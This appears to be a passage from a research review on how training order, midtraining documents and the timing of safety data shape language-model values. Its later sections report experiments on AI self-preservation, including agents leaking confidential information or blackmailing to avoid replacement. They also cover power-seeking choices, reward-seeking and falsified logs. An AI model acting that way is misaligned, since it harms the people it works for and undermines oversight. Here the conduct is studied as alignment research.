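| | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
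| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 80.1% | 83.9% |
| | Coherence | 66.0% | 57.0% | 59.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 57.4% | 58.7% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| | Honesty | 82.4% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness before helpfulness gives 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness. The reverse order is worse on both, at 59.7% and 55.4%, so the choice of order doesn't trade one value for the other here. PKU-SafeRLHF shows the same pattern with smaller gaps.

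HelpSteer2 shows a trade-off between verbosity and coherence. Each scores higher when it is trained last, verbosity by 3.8 points and coherence by 2.8. On UltraFeedback, the second round of training improved both values in both orders, and the order made almost no difference to instruction following.

All these gaps are small. A score of 60% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the 1.7-point and 2.4-point gaps on HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues ran each order only once, with a single random seed, so differences between seeds could also explain some of the gaps.

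The second stage has a much larger effect than the order. Harmlessness training cut helpfulness from 66.1% to 55.4% on HH-RLHF and from 67.3% to 57.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. But harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed near 96% after helpfulness training. A strong enough signal seems to protect a value from later training on another.

### How far the results are from the ideal case

Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so in the ideal case the effects of the two rounds add up and the order makes no difference. In theory, for example, the final helpfulness margin in either order should equal the helpfulness margin after helpfulness training alone plus the helpfulness margin after harmlessness training alone. Bhandari and colleagues report all the numbers needed to check this.

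| Dataset | Value | Predicted margin | Actual, this value first | Actual, this value last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| | Helpfulness | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| | Coherence | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| | Helpfulness | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
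| | Honesty | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The prediction is off by at most about 27%, across margins that range from 0.2 to 17. Much of what looks like forgetting is therefore a drop that training on the second objective would have caused anyway. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 when it started from the helpful model and by 0.508 when it started from the original model.

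On HH-RLHF, harmlessness ended higher when it was trained first, mainly because helpfulness training then reduced it less. Helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.362 when it started from the original model, but by only 0.218 when it started from a model already trained for harmlessness.

This fit doesn't prove that the stages reached their optimum, because small changes to a network also add up to much the same result in either order. These stages were short, from about 58 steps for coherence to 875 for the UltraFeedback objectives.

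On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin from 0.62 to 1.23 but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 9.9 points. The model must have gained a lot on some pairs while falling behind the original model on many others.

To find which pairs change most, Bhandari and colleagues sorted them into quarters by the model's confidence after the first round. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the highest-confidence quarter lost the most, and the lowest-confidence quarter lost nothing on average. On UltraFeedback, the highest-confidence quarter gained the most.

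### Nearly perpendicular gradients

Forgetting may occur because the second objective pushes the parameters in the opposite direction to the first. Bhandari and colleagues tested this by pausing during the second round of training to compute the first objective's gradient and compare it with the second's. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Across the eight runs, the average cosine ranged from −0.007 to 0.028.

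This is good evidence against a strong, steady conflict in which every step of the second round undoes the first, at least within the LoRA parameters. Bhandari and colleagues suggest less direct causes, such as drift, the difference in signal strength and the absence of the earlier data. They call the evidence suggestive rather than causal.

The second round of training can substantially change the first objective's results even when the cosine between their gradients is near zero. On UltraFeedback, instruction-following training raised the honesty margin from 5.3 to 13.1, although the average cosine in that run was −0.001. A large loss is also compatible with a cosine that close to zero. Tiny effects can accumulate over hundreds of steps, and random variation in small batches tends to pull the measured cosine towards zero even if the underlying gradients are related.

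Training order can matter even when the two objectives' gradients are perpendicular, because the Lie bracket depends on how a step on one objective changes the gradient of the other, and it can still be large.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the movement of the LoRA matrices in the second round with their position after the first, and again found an angle of about 90 degrees. This test is weaker than it looks, because LoRA normally starts half of its matrices at random values. With the settings used here, those values alone would have a length of about 48.9. The lengths measured after the first round were all between 48.7 and 49.5, so the position at that point consisted almost entirely of the random starting values, and movement in nearly any direction would be perpendicular to it.

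### Order effects in generated answers

*OrthAlign* tested the effect of training order by evaluating answers that the models wrote themselves, rather than fixed responses. One AI model judged whether answers to harmful requests were safe. Another compared the helpfulness of answers to ordinary requests, with instructions to ignore any harm in them. Training started from a version of Llama 3 that had been through SFT but not preference training.

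| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly here, since training on either one alone makes the model worse on the other. OrthAlign's method gives much better combinations of the two, but training on harmlessness last still raises harmlessness by 4.6 points and lowers helpfulness by 9.3 points compared with the opposite order.

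It is unclear from the paper which order is better for plain DPO, without OrthAlign's method. In the order test, training helpfulness first gives an average of 68.7 (75.1 for harmlessness and 62.4 for helpfulness), and training harmlessness first gives 64.4. But another table gives 69.4 for what appears to be the same harmlessness-first setup.

These order effects are larger than those on HH-RLHF, and each value does better when it is trained last. The effects may be larger because the stages were stronger. OrthAlign's runs made three passes through their data at a learning rate of 0.0001, while Bhandari and colleagues made one pass through theirs at half that rate. In the earlier example with two losses and one parameter, longer stages increased the last objective's advantage. But the two studies also used different data and tests, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

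More objectives can make sequential training much worse. For comparison with its own method, *STAGE* trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 preference dimensions one after another. The model's average over 16 benchmarks fell from 52.4 to 23.1 in one order and to 14.8 in the reverse order. The 8-point gap between the orders is large, but the average fell by more than half in both. STAGE's own method, which keeps earlier objectives active as new ones join, reached 62.9. All these results come from single runs.

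### Reinforcement learning across domains

Reinforcement learning adds another source of order effects because the model learns from its own responses. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general chat and mathematics in both orders. A reward model scored the chat responses, and a program checked the mathematical answers. Each stage went through its data twice.

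The two orders produced similar trade-offs, with chat first slightly better on average. But mathematics training after chat sharply reduced the chat score, while chat training after mathematics harmed mathematics performance less.

Cai and colleagues also found that an earlier stage can limit how much the model learns later, an effect they call rigidity. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than one trained only on chat. A model trained on chat and then mathematics scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than one trained only on mathematics.

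Cai and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy, and chat training raised it. A model that starts the chat stage with less varied outputs has fewer kinds of response to learn from, much as the model in the household-chemicals example could get stuck on blunt answers. They therefore recommend starting with the domains that keep outputs varied.

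They also found that the gradients often conflicted when they trained a Llama model on both domains at once. Training on several objectives therefore does not always produce the nearly perpendicular gradients that Bhandari and colleagues found.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) tested all six training orders of mathematics, science and puzzles, then all six with logic in place of puzzles. In both sets, training on mathematics before science consistently did better than the reverse. This is stronger evidence for a preferred order than a single swap would be, because the advantage held wherever the third domain came. However, the results concern accuracy on reasoning tasks, and accuracy in mathematics doesn't conflict with accuracy in science the way caution can conflict with helpfulness.

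Forgetting between stages can also reverse. *ACLArena* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then information search, then online shopping tasks, then instruction following. Its score on a test of factual questions rose from 13.3 to 22.0 after the mathematics stage and to 45.2 after the search stage. The score fell to 14.6 after the shopping stage, then recovered to 33.5 after the instruction-following stage, even though that stage was not meant to teach search. Some of the lost ability must still have been in the model after the shopping stage, so measuring the permanent loss at that point would have greatly overstated it.

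### Nemotron-Cascade: from general to specialised

NVIDIA gives the best-documented reasons for choosing a particular order. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that went through five stages of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage used a reward model trained on preference data, and the next four covered instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order.

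Training runs from general to specialised so that generic behaviour doesn't overwrite specialised skills. Preference training comes first because it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for useful reasoning within a fixed length. Wang and colleagues had earlier tried putting mathematics and programming before preference training and instruction following. They dropped that order after finding that mathematics training worked better, and needed fewer steps, when it followed preference training.

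The table tracks scores for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The preference score comes from ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult user requests. The instruction score comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits.

| After this stage | Preference | Instructions | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) |
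|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| Preference training | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Competitive programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

Once a score had risen in its own stage, later stages never lowered it by more than about 3 points, even though Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty. In theory, if a stage without this penalty ran to the optimum on the same prompts as earlier stages, the model would end up optimized only for that stage's objective. But these stages stopped well short of the optimum, and Wang and colleagues kept the overlap between the stages' prompts as small as they could.

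They give three further reasons for the small losses. The model keeps producing its earlier behaviours during reinforcement learning, so useful ones continue to earn reward. The training also raises expected reward without forcing the model to match a specific text. Finally, the rewards overlap, since more concise and accurate answers help in every domain. They expect forgetting to return when rewards sharply conflict on similar prompts, for example if one stage rewards brevity and another rewards detailed steps.

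Preference training and instruction following come closest to such a conflict. Preference training, the first stage, cut the instruction-following score by 20.7 points, partly because its reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can clash with strict constraints. Instruction training can reward poor writing, because its checking program would give full marks to a terrible summary that stayed under the word limit.

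Wang and colleagues report "much worse results" when they reversed these two stages, but they give no numbers. They also reduced the conflict in two ways unrelated to order. For the model in the table, they ran instruction training only on answers without a long chain of reasoning. For the models that always reason, they added the preference score to the reward for following instructions.

### Why the next version changed the order

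Three months later, NVIDIA moved instruction following to the start. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model, of which about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. After SFT, the stages were:

1. instruction following
2. a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output
3. distillation from several earlier checkpoints
4. preference training
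5. long documents
6. competitive programming
7. software engineering

Yang and colleagues say that no training order is best for every model, because the right one depends on how a model behaves and learns. Their rule is to find an order that limits interference between domains while fully training the most important ones. Better SFT data and more complex reinforcement learning tasks had changed their model's behaviour enough that it needed a new order.

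The order was swapped because instruction training still harmed the preference score, while the new preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to train instruction following first and repair the preference score afterwards. On IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, the model scored 83.1% after the instruction stage and 82.9% at the end of training.

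Yang and colleagues credit this to a new kind of reward model, which reasons about two responses before scoring them. But the preference stage was also much gentler, lasting about 30 steps with a small KL penalty, compared with about 800 steps and no penalty in the first version. This difference may also explain why the best order changed.

Neither NVIDIA report gives scores for the same model trained in two complete orders, and the two versions started from different pretrained models. The reports are therefore better evidence of how developers choose an order than of how much the order matters. Like the K2 Team, NVIDIA chose its orders for performance.

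The third stage, on-policy distillation, lets developers repair some of the damage from earlier stages. The model learned from three teachers, all taken from Yang and colleagues' own pipeline. The mathematics teacher was the model after SFT, before any reinforcement learning. The second had been trained on preferences, and the third came from the instruction-following and mixed-domain stages.

On difficult requests in a newer version of ArenaHard, 52 steps of distillation from earlier checkpoints raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of preference training reached only 80.7. A developer who keeps old checkpoints can therefore recover abilities that a later stage has weakened. The balance among these abilities then depends partly on which checkpoints serve as teachers and how many prompts each one gets.

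## How far do the values a model starts with decide where it ends?

Experiments on order start from the same model and vary the sequence of training stages. Other experiments give identical later training to models that start with different values. If those models end up alike, the later training determined the outcome, but if they remain different, the starting point still matters.

### Stances form early in fine-tuning

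Bhatia and colleagues followed four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, through SFT and then preference optimisation. SFT changed the models' stances on contested questions within a small fraction of the run. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration nearly reached its peak within the first 9% of steps.

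The models' stances followed their training data. Among WildChat conversations on topics close to the test questions, 72% took a neutral stance. In a sample of 500 neutral conversations, 62% of the responses declined to engage and 38% gave a balanced answer. The responses came from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse such questions. In Alpaca, 67% of the comparable examples supported the position in question. A developer who picks one of these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions therefore also picks the stances the model starts the next stage with.

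Engels and Nanda (2026) report similar evidence from a production model, Google's Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, they find that SFT causes many of the model's safety-relevant properties and that such properties are hard to filter out. Two of the traits they studied, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the example responses. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not.

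Preference optimisation on standard datasets then changed the models in Bhatia and colleagues' study much less. Across the three topics and three algorithms they report for UltraFeedback, most changes in stance were below 0.2. They call these changes "minimal", which slightly understates the largest, a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action.

### A wider gap between chosen and rejected answers

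Two explanations fit this result. Preference optimisation may be unable to change a model's values, or the standard data may not train the model to change them, because the chosen and rejected responses usually take nearly the same stance. To test which explanation was right, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset, one that always preferred the supporting response and one that always preferred the opposing response.

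They trained models on both versions with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a common form of the reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty described earlier. SimPO has no reference policy and only trains the model to make the preferred response more probable per token than the rejected one by a fixed margin. The table shows how far each algorithm moved the Llama model that had been trained on WildChat. The averages are unweighted means of the changes reported for the 11 topics.

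| | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Change in support when data favour support** | | | |
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.53 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.43 | +0.84 |
| Average of 11 topics | 0.00 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| **Change in opposition when data favour opposition** | | | |
| Immigration | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Abortion | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.90 |
| Average of 11 topics | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.49 |

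DPO can overturn the stances that SFT leaves behind. The probability that the model assigned to opposing abortion rose by 0.90, so it must have been at most 0.10 before DPO and at least 0.90 after.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards stances it doesn't. The figures for this model are limited evidence for that claim. On average, DPO moved the model slightly further towards opposition than towards support, although opposition generally started lower and so could rise a long way without becoming the main stance. SimPO fits the description better, because it strengthened support on several topics and hardly ever created opposition.

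The ranking of the algorithms is also less general than the table suggests. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a smaller β did allow more movement. But from another of their starting models, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, versus 0.31 for DPO, and opposition to climate action by 0.42, versus 0.11. So how much a stage changes existing values depends on the model as well as the algorithm. The DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times that of the other two, so some of DPO's advantage in the table may come from larger steps.

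### Documents that explain later examples

Midtraining can change the starting point before SFT begins. In the cheese experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues' midtraining documents determined whether a model learned to value affordability or Americanness. The SFT conversations couldn't determine this, because a preference for cream cheese over Brie is consistent with either value. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

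The size of this effect varies a great deal between models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. Documents that praise American culture can make a model more pro-American without any help from cheese, so they measured what the two kinds of training achieve together beyond their separate effects:

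interaction = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how often the model expresses the value. If the documents really control what the model learns from the cheese data, the interaction should be positive. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve tests (two values on six models), marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. A Llama model, for example, had an interaction of 0.16 for American values but −0.04 for affordability. These were single training runs, and part of the original data was not public, so the repetition is approximate. Still, it suggests that the neat split between the two original models owes something to simple spillover from the documents.

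Li and colleagues also tested a higher-stakes case, in which the model acts as a company's email agent and discovers that it may soon be replaced. It could prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking confidential information. They wrote a model spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained one set of models on documents about this spec, then on ordinary conversations that followed it and included the model's reasoning. They trained another set on the conversations alone.

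| Share of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Training on either the documents or the conversations alone did not come close to this result. The conversations were single exchanges in which nobody threatened to replace the model, so they left open what an agent should do in that position, and the documents settled this. This result has held up better than the cheese experiment. When Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had released, they found harmful action rates of 3% and 11% after both kinds of training.

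The documents' content also matters. Li and colleagues compared a spec that only stated five rules with one that explained the reasons for them and one that added detailed sub-rules. Models given bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations.

The advantage of a good starting point can shrink as later training grows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 models trained on the documents needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. But with the most conversations, Qwen3 models trained without the documents caught up when the conversations included reasoning. Both versions then took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

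### When 2% of the examples disagree

Real fine-tuning data are rarely ambiguous by design, as the cheese conversations were. Baines and colleagues built a setting that let them control exactly how ambiguous the later data were. The model is a dispatcher that assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can hire the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that never mentions cost and selects among the qualified crews mainly by who has had the least work.

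Researchers trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave every model the same fine-tuning on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. They tested the models on assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest. These tests are value trade-offs because no choice can satisfy both aims.

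| GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Charter documents: follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit documents: picks the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the outcome. Although the documents totalled 190 million tokens, replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents reversed the model's preference in both cases. Across three models, the make-up of the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than even large changes in the number of documents.

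The small share is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples, 98% of the total, are correct under either aim. Only the 164 conflicting examples provide evidence about which aim to follow. For the model with charter documents, the odds of following the charter fell from 9 to 1 in favour to about 7 to 1 against, a factor of 60. If every conflicting example had changed the odds by the same proportion, each would have lowered them by only 2.5%.

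The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, it followed the charter at about the same rate even as the price difference between the charter's crew and the cheapest one grew. After the 2% of profit-seeking examples, it followed the charter less often as that difference grew.

An evaluator who only talked to the models would have missed this change. The two models trained on text about the charter, one with the conflicting examples and one without, were about equally accurate about its clauses and about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

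Conflicting data had a weaker effect on the email agents. Baines and colleagues repeated that experiment on Qwen2.5 and replaced some of the conversations with versions that went against the spec. With 2% replaced, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in models that had read the documents and from 44% to 65% in models that hadn't, so the gap between the two groups only narrowed from 38 points to 34. With 20% replaced, the models that had read the documents reached 67%, the same rate as the initial model, but the models that hadn't still did worse. On Qwen3, the models that had read the documents returned to the initial rate only when 80% of the conversations were replaced.

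Li and colleagues reported a flatter response to conflicting data in their models trained with documents. But the curve for those models began at about 50% harmful actions, so it had much less room to rise. They had reported 5% for the same training elsewhere.

The two settings probably gave different results because of the rest of the training data. In the dispatch task the remaining examples were neutral between the aims, whereas in the email experiment they all followed the spec and kept reinforcing it. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they did find that a dispatch mixture with 10% of examples for each aim and 80% ambiguous weakened both starting preferences.

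### Reading about well-behaved AI

The documents in these experiments described a particular set of rules. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether general writing about AI has a similar effect. A model trained on many stories about scheming machines might learn that AI systems scheme, and then scheme itself when told that it is an AI.

The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary web text and the second on data that excluded most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing a difficult choice behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help the model keep its goals, gain resources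 or avoid being shut down. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around the scenarios in only one of the two sets of questions.

| Share of misaligned choices, before post-training | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

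Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they worked just as well on the questions that had no matching documents.

All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The safety examples in SFT and DPO mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking, so post-training covered little of what the models differed on.

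A bad starting point did not persist in the same way. After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour can make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, starting with worse values can lead to a better outcome, and a developer can't assume that models will rank the same from one checkpoint to the next.

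OpenAI tested the midtraining part of this data using three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. One copy was trained on roughly 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on a similar amount about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

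On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three behaved much better than the original models. On most conversational tests, the two copies that had read about AI scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, which included chances to falsify logs or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. On one benchmark of care for people's long-term well-being, the copy that had read about misaligned AI did best.

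OpenAI's researchers tentatively suggest that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. On nearly all the conversation tests, scores rose as that training went on, and the additional training mattered more than which documents the model had read.

OpenAI's result is some evidence against the view that a starting point survives whenever later training ignores it. Most of the documents' effect disappeared even though no safety examples contradicted them. The two studies differ in model size, amount of text and type of later training, so we can't tell from them which difference was responsible. Reinforcement learning is a leading candidate because it can favour some traits over others even when nobody wrote an example about them.

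### Traits at the start of reinforcement learning

In the simplest account of how reinforcement learning changes existing traits, an ideal training stage with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two habits that earn the same reward therefore keep the same ratio, so a habit that starts out twice as common as another stays twice as common. When the rewards differ by d, the ratio changes by a factor of exp(d/β), and the starting ratio determines only how much extra reward the rarer habit needs to catch up.

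Training that moves in small steps without this penalty can widen the differences a model starts with. Suppose a model has two habits, either of which solves a task and earns a reward of 1. It uses habit A on 2% of attempts and habit B on 1%, and fails the other 97%, earning 0. The model has one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, and each step follows the gradient of the average reward. A's score initially rises twice as fast as B's because the model uses A twice as often. This makes A more common, which speeds up its growth further.

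| | Habit A | Habit B | Failure | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 1% | 97% | 2 to 1 |
| Later | 43% | 7% | 50% | 6 to 1 |
| Later still | 74% | 7% | 20% | 11 to 1 |

A and B earn the same reward, but A ends up far ahead because it started ahead. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's alignment just before heavy reinforcement learning deserves attention. The figures above wouldn't carry over to a language model, because its habits share parameters, but its training has the same feedback between use and reinforcement.

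A trait that starts out more common can still be overtaken by one that earns more reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address them. Where training pressures are strong, a trait's frequency at the start is a poor guide to its frequency at the end.

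Varied training tasks may let a general strategy overtake narrower habits that were much more common at the start, because a habit that helps in one kind of task is reinforced only there, while a general strategy is reinforced everywhere. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about what will earn reward and then does it. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also treats the final likelihood of a pattern of thought as depending on both its initial likelihood and selection during training. None of this implies that good initial values will always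 last. They last if they earn at least as much reward as the alternatives, or if the alternatives are too rare to catch up in the time available.

The dispatch experiment shows that a reward can unintentionally favour one value over another. Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments, where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. On a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points with SFT, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. After this reinforcement learning, models with and without the documents all favoured the cheapest crew by a small majority.

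Both aims nominally earned the same reward. But finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while the charter requires checking several qualifications and then applying a series of tie-breaks. A model that has to answer at once will presumably make more mistakes with the charter, and so earn less by following it. Baines and colleagues do not test this explanation.

When the model could reason before choosing a crew, the documents made it moderately more likely to follow the charter, though this advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, the model still knew most of the charter after reinforcement learning but followed it less.

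### What later data leave open

A model's starting values persist best when later training data don't settle the trade-off, but even then they don't always persist. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on five of the charter's seven clauses. Every example now favoured the charter over profit, and none contradicted the two omitted clauses, which the models had read about during midtraining.

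All the models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully, even without the documents. On the two missing clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With the documents, the models still broke these clauses about half the time or more. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those clauses with general descriptions, so the models had learned partly from these earlier demonstrations and not just from principles.

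The result was worse in a second setting, where the documents described an invented programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples used only four of them. As fine-tuning went on, the models used those four more and the other four less. Use of the four missing rules fell from 48% before fine-tuning to 9% after the larger of two doses in the smallest model, and from 75% to 50% in the largest. One possible reason is that the model learns from a rule's absence in correct programs that good programs don't use it, so examples can shift behavior they don't appear to address.

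These tasks are narrow, most conditions had one training run, and the researchers expect leading laboratories to have better midtraining methods. The results still suggest where a model's starting values are likely to matter. Ordinary post-training contains many examples of when to refuse and when to help, so it will probably determine the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness on familiar requests, whatever the model's earlier leanings. Earlier values are more likely to survive in situations that later examples hardly cover, such as an agent learning that it is about to be replaced, unless habits rewarded elsewhere lead to different behavior.

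## Does the timing or strength of an objective leave lasting marks?

A developer can train two models from the same starting point on the same objectives, but introduce an objective at different times or weight it differently during the run. Unless later training erases the effects of these choices, the models can behave differently even if their training ended with the same settings.

### Safety data at different points in pretraining

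In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated as safe, so the model that never received safety data was trained on safe text throughout.

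The safety data came from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which had cut the success rate of attacks on its models from 38.8% to 8.4%. The data include harmful web pages rewritten to explain why the material is dangerous, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker in such text.

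The marker makes safer text generation possible. In ordinary decoding, the model samples each token from its ten most likely choices. A method called SafeBeam instead extends ten candidate answers in parallel and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next.

| | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
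| Safety after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Safety after fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Resistance to optimised jailbreaks | little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Fewest refusals of harmless requests | 0% or 20% | later starts |

With ordinary decoding, the model that never received safety data was the least safe after pretraining, so filtering out harmful text was worse than explaining it. Introducing safety data 60% of the way through pretraining worked well at first but lost its advantage once the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Two start times can therefore look about equally good until the models are trained on something unrelated to safety.

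Sam and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that a model trained on general text first may retain later safety training more firmly. Their explanation for SafeBeam has more support. The method needs a model that reliably associates the marker with harmful content, and starting early gives the model more practice. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations was also best at telling safe text from harmful text when the markers were present from the beginning. But this doesn't explain the results for jailbreak attacks, which use a search algorithm to find a string that makes the model comply. SafeBeam resisted these best when the safety data started later.

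With ordinary decoding, an early start slightly reduced refusals of harmless requests. With SafeBeam, it slightly increased them, but the answers the model did give were more helpful.

Starting later also means training on less safety data. If safety data made up a constant share of the mixture, the 20% start used 80% as much of it as the 0% start, and the 60% start used only 40% as much. This difference could explain why an early start was best for SafeBeam and why the 60% start held up less well after the mathematics training. It less easily explains why the 20% start beat the 0% start under ordinary decoding, unless the extra safety data did harm. The models also differed in general knowledge, with accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, at 12.7% for the 0% start and 5.8% for the 60% start.

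An experimenter could separate the effect of timing from that of amount by giving one model the same safety data as the 60% start, but spread over the whole run. Repeating the pretraining would also help, because the variation in attack success that Sam and colleagues report comes from sampling the same models five times, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

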